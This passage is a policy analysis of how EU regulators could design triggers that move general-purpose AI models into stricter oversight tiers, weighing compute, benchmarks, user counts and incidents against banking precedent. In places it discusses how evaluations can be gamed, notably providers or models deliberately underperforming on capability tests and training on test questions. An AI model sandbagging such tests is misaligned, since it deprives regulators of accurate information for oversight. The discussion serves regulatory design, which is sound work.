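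AI models also change faster than banks. According to research by the British AI Security Institute, cited in a Council of the EU document, the length of cybersecurity tasks that the best models can complete without human help has been doubling over months rather than years. If it doubled every six months, an authority that delayed for 18 months, the upper end of Cole and White's range for failing banks, would face models that could handle tasks eight times as long.

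Companies can also replace a model while an authority is still investigating it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can say it has shut down the model and is using a different one. A bank cannot get rid of its bad loans as easily. An order against a single model may therefore come too late to matter, even if the authority acts reasonably quickly, unless the order also changes how the company tests and contains its next model.

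## How could reclassification triggers for AI be designed?

A reclassification trigger has to use information that the authority already receives or can get quickly, because a company can replace a model before the authority finishes investigating it. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) published studies in which outside experts proposed ways to measure AI models for this purpose. The proposals do not bind the Commission.

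The main candidates differ in how early they can fire, which matters because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

| Trigger | What it measures | Who reports it | Earliest it can fire | How it errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable compute threshold | Size of the training effort | Provider | Before training | Misses efficient models and later improvements |
| Capability tests | General ability | Provider, or the authority if it runs the tests | After training | Tests wear out, and providers can underperform on purpose |
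| Capability and safety tests together | General ability and readiness to help with particular harms | Provider or outside testers | After training | Safety tests are immature and have gaps |
| Behavioural change | Difference between the old and new versions | Company that modified the model | After each modification | Ignores added tools and may flag harmless changes |
| Number of users | How many people use the model directly | Companies that offer the model | After months of use | Misses dangerous models with few users |
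| Serious incidents | Harm that has already happened | Provider, victims or researchers | After the harm | Misses undetected incidents and penalises careful monitoring |

### Moving the compute threshold

Erben and colleagues, who want regulators to concentrate on the most advanced models, suggest raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations and reviewing it twice a year. They compare three ways of adjusting it and find that companies could game all of them.

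A formula could set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. If that run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. The threshold would change without a committee having to meet, but a leading developer could raise it above its own smaller models by announcing a very large run. Reviews at fixed dates leave time for consultation, but companies can time their training around them. A permanent expert staff could instead change the threshold whenever technical developments warranted it. Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer this option, although companies would get less warning and could still influence the staff by choosing what to disclose.

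A new threshold has to suit the models that will appear before the next review. According to the study, the compute used for frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year, roughly doubling every six months. Under the AI Act, a change normally takes effect three to six months after the Commission adopts it. The Commission might therefore have to set a threshold for models a year ahead, when the largest training runs could be five times as big.

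Compute is still the only candidate trigger that can apply before a model exists. Erben and colleagues recommend that a provider notify the authority when it commits computing resources, which may be a few days to four weeks before training. The provider would send more detail once training ends and again when the model is final. The first notice contains little information about risk, but it gives the authority time to find staff. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors assembled their new team more than a year after the bank moved into the stricter tier.

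### Testing capabilities and safety

An authority could also test directly whether a model matches the most advanced ones, which is how the Act defines high-impact capabilities. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) combines scores from existing benchmarks into one weighted score. It sets the weights with principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of scores along which models differ most. Its example uses results from more than 30 models on four benchmarks: GPQA-diamond (hard questions for experts, weighted 3.27), MMLU-Pro (general knowledge, 2.60), MATH-level-5 (mathematics, 2.30) and HumanEval (programming, 1.98). A model's score is calculated by multiplying each result, expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1, by its weight, then adding the four products and subtracting 5.25.

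The authority then picks a reference model that only just belongs in the stricter tier. The study uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99. Suppose Tern, the hypothetical model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, gets 75, 50, 60 and 85 per cent on the four benchmarks. Its score is about 1.40, so it would enter the stricter tier under this test even though its compute is below the threshold.

To limit costs, Hobbhahn and colleagues would test in stages. A model that scores below 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. The rest would take the science and mathematics questions, and only those that passed these too would take the expensive tests of longer programming work. The percentages are illustrative.

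The experts recommend updating the benchmarks and the reference model every six months. As the reference model improves, older models would drop out of the tier, an exit that the Act now lacks. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. The study defines a benchmark as saturated once the three best models score within one percentage point of its maximum, and it suggested in 2025 that HumanEval might already no longer separate frontier models. The best models have since solved much of what was hard then, so an authority would need a new basket of benchmarks.

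A general score can also miss a specific danger. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) therefore proposes a "dual trigger" that pairs capability tests with tests of whether a model produces harmful output or helps with attacks. Every general-purpose model would go through a light first screen. Only models that are capable, raise warning signs or are intended for sensitive uses would go on to the more resource-intensive safety tests.

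These safety tests are not ready to be the only basis for a model's tier. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 such tests. Many cover a very narrow subject, and many rely on questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. Tests of cyberattack skills are fairly mature, while those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage.

The proposal also does not specify how to combine the two results. If a model is reclassified only when both are bad, a mediocre model that readily helps with weapons stays in the ordinary tier, although Vanschoren wants to catch such models. If one bad result is enough, the authority may flag much of the market, since many models fail more than 10 per cent of the prompts in one widely used safety benchmark. As a compromise, one bad result could start a review, and the authority could move a model out of the ordinary tier immediately only if both are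 bad.

A good safety result should not cancel out a high capability score, because safety tests often measure a model with its safeguards switched on. The Commission already does not accept safeguards as grounds for removing a capable model from the systemic-risk tier.

### Watching a model after release

Companies keep changing their models, so an authority needs to know when an old test result no longer applies. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) describes two direct ways to measure a change. The first rates the original and modified models on several broad abilities and adds up the differences. The second compares their answers question by question, on a scale where 1 means identical answers and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For example, two versions that each answer 80 per cent of four-option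 questions correctly would agree about 65 per cent of the time by chance. If they agree 90 per cent of the time, they score about 0.71.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to compare broad abilities because general-purpose models do many kinds of work. Adding up the differences also helps with small updates. Suppose the limit for a new assessment is 1, and one update raises Tern's programming level by 0.6 and the next raises its science level by 0.6. Neither update exceeds the limit alone, but together they add up to a difference of 1.2 from the version the authority originally assessed. The authority would therefore have to compare each new version with that one rather than with the previous version.

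Pacchiardi and colleagues do not propose a limit, which they regard as a policy choice. They also do not count added tools as a change to the model, so an assistant that gains access to email and a programming environment would not trigger reclassification. A company could also retrain a model to comply with dangerous requests without changing its abilities. The researchers suggest that future work could add a profile of such tendencies. Researchers still need to test how well faster proxies, such as the compute or data used for fine-tuning, predict changes in behaviour.

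The number of users measures a different kind of risk. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on bias. A model that always produces arguments against the same policy has little effect in one conversation but might shift public opinion over millions of them, even if it is not especially capable.

Röttger and colleagues propose that companies report every month how many people sent a model more than a set number of requests. A company that only sells access to other businesses would undercount, because one customer might run an app with a million users. The app's owner would therefore report its own users, and the authority would add up the figures. The experts expect the reporting duty to start at thousands of users and cover hundreds of companies. The reclassification trigger would probably be in the millions of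 users. They suggest collecting figures for several months before setting either threshold, because nobody yet knows how users are distributed. They leave open whether the Act allows this reporting duty.

A company that releases a new version every few months could keep restarting the count. The authority could prevent this by combining the counts for all versions that come from the same pre-training run, as the Commission's guidelines already do for compute.

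Serious incidents are the most direct evidence of danger, but they come too late to prevent the first harm. The Act's reporting duty for general-purpose models applies only in the systemic-risk tier, so an authority will hear least about the models that might need to move up. Unless legislators extend the duty, it would have to rely on reports from victims, researchers and companies that use the model. Because counting incidents penalises companies that test and monitor carefully, it is better for a single serious incident to start a review than to move a model to the higher tier automatically.

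### ChatGPT and the 45 million threshold

The EU already has a working trigger based on user numbers. The Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online platforms, puts its strictest duties on search engines and platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Brandstätter and Tar (2026) reported in *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU digital rulebook* that it was the first standalone AI service to come under the Commission's direct supervision through the DSA.

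The service had passed the threshold long before. ChatGPT's search feature averaged 41.3 million monthly users in the six months to March 2025, nearly four times as many as in the previous half-year, according to Search Engine Land. At that rate of growth, it had probably passed the 45 million threshold by the end of the period. In October, Euronews (2025) reported that the next average was 120.4 million. The latest figure on OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page is 185.6 million, for the six months to September 2026.

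The Commission took about ten months to act on the October figure. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reported that the Commission had hoped to finish its assessment in the first quarter of 2026. In late April, just after OpenAI declared about 159 million users, the Commission was still assessing the case (Brandstätter (2026), in *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*).

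Nobody disputed the number. According to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), the open question is whether a service that writes an answer instead of listing links is a search engine. That doubt only partly explains the delay. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that both OpenAI and the Commission had treated ChatGPT as subject to the general rules for search engines since 2024.

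WhatsApp's channels offer a rough comparison. According to Reuters, they averaged 51.7 million users in the first half of 2025, and the Commission designated them on 26 January 2026. That was nearly seven months after the period ended, compared with eleven for ChatGPT. A precise user threshold did not produce a quick decision even for a more familiar kind of service, and an unsettled definition may have added several months for ChatGPT.

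ChatGPT has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, according to the European Commission's announcement *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It must assess and reduce risks, including those to minors, mental health and elections. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that it must undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. The deadline falls more than a year and a half after the service probably crossed the threshold.

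The trigger also measured only part of the service, because OpenAI counts people who use ChatGPT's search feature, not everyone who chats with it. Vermeulen and Lemoine consider it uncertain how far the new duties extend to the rest of the product. Designation under the DSA does not change the AI Act tier of the models inside ChatGPT, because the DSA regulates services.

In a review published in November 2025, the Commission found the 45 million threshold in its designation rules well suited to a changing market, according to *The European Commission has published its first report under Article 91*, a summary by the Polish regulator UKE. The Commission was judging its own rules, nine months before it decided on ChatGPT.

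### Automatic or discretionary?

An automatic rule moves a model as soon as a measurement crosses a line. Under a discretionary rule, officials look at each case first, so they wrongly flag fewer models but take longer. One way to compare them is to add the cost of both errors:

cost = false flags × compliance cost + dangerous models × yearly harm × months of delay ÷ 12

This illustration uses invented figures. Each of five dangerous models causes €60 million of harm a year until it moves to the stricter tier. Compliance costs €3 million for each safe model that an authority wrongly puts in that tier.

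| | Automatic rule | Discretionary rule |
|---|---|---|
| False flags | 20 | 4 |
| Delay | 1 month | 9 months |
| Cost of false flags | €60 million | €12 million |
| Harm during the delay | €25 million | €225 million |
| Total | €85 million | €237 million |

The automatic rule costs much less than discretion, although it wrongly flags five times as many models. The two cost the same if each dangerous model causes €14.4 million of harm a year, and discretion is cheaper if the harm is lower. At the original level of harm, discretion would also be cheaper if officials could decide in less than about three months.

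The example assumes that the automatic rule finds every dangerous model. Each model it misses for a full year adds €55 million, so three misses would bring the rule's cost to €250 million and eliminate its advantage. The example also assumes that the stricter tier prevents all further harm. If the tier prevented only half, the break-even point would double to €28.8 million.

Experience in banking supports the assumption that automatic triggers lead supervisors to act faster. Under capital thresholds enacted in 1991, US supervisors closed most critically undercapitalised banks on time, whereas supervisors with more discretion had left insolvent thrifts open for years. The evidence that automatic rules reduce losses is much weaker. An automatic rule for AI would also depend on measures that are less settled than bank capital.

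In the ChatGPT case, counting users required no judgement, but deciding what kind of service ChatGPT was took time. This suggests that legislators could define types of service in advance, make entry into a tier automatic, and leave officials to decide who deserves an exception.

### One step or a ladder?

A single step forces the authority to choose between the full duties and none. With a ladder, it can respond to weak evidence with mild measures. For general-purpose models, the steps might be:

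- The provider sends the authority its test results, user numbers and reports of incidents.
- Outside evaluators test the model.
- The provider takes on all the duties of the systemic-risk tier.
- The authority restricts or withdraws the model.

In the same invented example, suppose all 25 flagged models start on a light first step after one month. This step costs each safe model's provider €0.5 million and prevents half the harm from the dangerous models. Three months later, the authority has reviewed every model and moves up the five dangerous ones, along with four safe ones by mistake. The false flags cost €22 million and the harm comes to €62.5 million. The total of €84.5 million is almost the same as for the automatic rule. However, the ladder is a good choice when nobody knows how dangerous the models are, because it is the cheapest of the three options whenever yearly harm per model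 is between about €4 million and €61 million.

GAO's work on early warnings supports mild first steps, because most banks that showed a warning sign would still have been open a year later. The main evidence against ladders is that many of the banks that failed after 2007 fell through the capital categories too fast for the early measures to help. A new AI model can also be among the most capable in the world on its first day, so an authority must be able to place it directly on a higher step.

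### Disputes, deadlines and checks

When a provider contests a classification, somebody has to bear the risk until the authority decides. Under the AI Act, a provider above the compute threshold must meet the stricter duties in the meantime. But under the DSA, OpenAI had no such additional duties during the ten months the Commission considered ChatGPT's designation.

Experience in banking favours duties that take effect immediately. The main restrictions on an undercapitalised bank apply without an order, so it cannot keep paying dividends while its lawyers negotiate. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors instead tried to agree on terms and ran out of time. But studies of the 1991 law do not separate the effect of these immediate restrictions from that of the law's other measures, so the case for them rests more on the reasoning that insolvent banks tend to gamble than on measured results.

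Interim duties are easier to defend if the authority can reverse them. A provider that wins its case has lost some money on extra tests and security. Delaying the publication of a model's weights harms the provider more, because competitors may gain ground, but the authority can still end the delay, whereas published weights cannot be recalled.

A deadline limits how long the dispute lasts. If the 90-day limit for closing banks had applied to ChatGPT's designation, counted from OpenAI's October figure, it would have expired in January 2026. The law needs to specify what happens if the authority misses the deadline. If the model moves up by default, officials cannot avoid a decision by waiting. However, a small office might move many models up only because it had not reached their files.

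When a deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. Loveland's findings suggest that bank supervisors could meet their 90-day limit and still act late, because the count began only when reported capital had fallen far enough. An AI authority could delay in the same way if its deadline began when it declared a file complete. Counting from the day the data arrive would be safer.

The data also need checking. Under the DSA, the Commission can designate a service on the basis of other information available to it, so a company cannot avoid designation by not publishing user figures. For compute, Erben and colleagues would require two separate estimates. One uses the model's size and training data. The other multiplies the number of chips by their maximum speed, the training time and the share of that speed achieved in practice. If Tern's maker used 4,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations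 a second, for 65 days at 40 per cent of full speed, the total is about 9 × 10^24, which agrees with the estimate from Tern's size and data.

The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a more than tenfold gap as evidence that a provider has broken the rules. This check would catch a company that hid most of its training compute, but not one that reported 9 × 10^24 after using 1.2 × 10^25. The authority could also estimate compute from electricity use, or protect employees who expose false figures.

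Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the authority repeat the provider's capability tests with the same methods. If the authority got substantially better results, its figures would replace the provider's.

Corrections to submitted accounts explained much of the fall in failing banks' reported capital, which is good evidence that checking changes the figures. The comparison with AI is weaker in one respect, because a bad loan leaves a trail of missed payments, while a model's low score may only mean that the testers did not find the right way to prompt it.

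### A way down

If models can never leave a tier, it fills up with old ones, which take up staff time needed for new ones. But if the threshold for entering and leaving is the same, a model can flip between tiers. Suppose models enter at a capability score of 1, and three tests of the same model give 1.02, 0.97 and 1.01. The model would enter, leave and enter again because of small variations between tests. If it could leave only when it scored below 0.8, it would stay in the tier throughout.

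The DSA uses a waiting period instead of a lower exit threshold. A service keeps its designation until it has had fewer than 45 million users during one full year. This keeps services near the threshold from repeatedly gaining and losing the designation. Roblox, for example, was only 1.6 million users above the threshold when the Commission designated it. Services can still lose their designation. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) notes that the designation of Stripchat, an adult video site, ended in May 2025 and its additional duties stopped four months later.

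A model's training compute never falls, so an exit rule based on compute has to compare the model with the frontier. For instance, a model might enter the tier at a tenth of the compute of the largest training run and leave below a thirtieth. If frontier compute grew fivefold a year, a model that began level with the largest run would fall below a tenth after about 17 months and below a thirtieth after about 25. The lower exit threshold makes classification more stable, but it would keep some harmless models in the tier for the extra eight months.

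Age alone should not be enough for a model to leave a stricter category, since an old model may still be able to help with an attack. The authority could also require a fresh test of the model's most dangerous abilities and no recent serious incidents.

Banking history is more useful for showing how exits from stricter regulation can go wrong than for deciding where to set the exit thresholds. When the thrifts' regulator lowered the capital requirement in the early 1980s, many weak thrifts met the rules without becoming any safer. Raising a compute threshold because the AI Office has too few staff could likewise free AI models from stricter rules without making them safer. Research on forbearance has not tested how far apart entry and exit thresholds should be, so an authority would have to choose the gap by trial and error.

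### Certainty, gaming and small firms

Companies may object that a moving threshold makes the law unpredictable, because a large training run takes two to six months and the threshold could change in that time. Erben and colleagues suggest publishing a non-binding range of likely future thresholds and setting a minimum period between changes. Legislators could also apply the threshold in force when the main training run began. With a formula, companies would know how the authority will set next year's threshold, though not the number itself, which is guidance the US withdrawal order of June 2026 did not give Anthropic.

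Companies can also game whatever an authority measures. Hobbhahn and colleagues would ban training on the test questions, and an authority could add secret ones. They expect reputation to discourage deliberate underperformance, because low scores make a model look weak to customers. Reputation works this way for tests of general ability, but not for tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score is good publicity, or for models that a company uses only internally and doesn't have to advertise. The authority should therefore run the tests of dangerous abilities itself.

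Using several triggers makes gaming harder, but it also produces more false alarms. If four independent triggers each wrongly flag 5 per cent of safe models, about 19 per cent of safe models will set off at least one. This is another reason to have most triggers only start a review and to reserve automatic reclassification for the most reliable measures.

Small firms would suffer most from false flags, since €3 million in compliance costs could close a start-up but would barely affect a large company. Vanschoren warns that an overly broad classification could burden small firms disproportionately, and suggests shared testing facilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues treat a benchmark as too expensive if it costs more than about $1,000 or takes a skilled employee more than three days. An exemption based purely on a firm's size would still be a mistake. As Röttger and colleagues point out, even a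 small provider can have a great many users, and a small team can also build a dangerous specialised model.

Complaints about cost can lead to a trigger being dropped, as happened in 1994 with the planned numerical limits on banks' asset quality and earnings. Legislators who face similar complaints about an AI trigger could keep it and make its first step cheaper, for example by asking small firms only for test results they already have.
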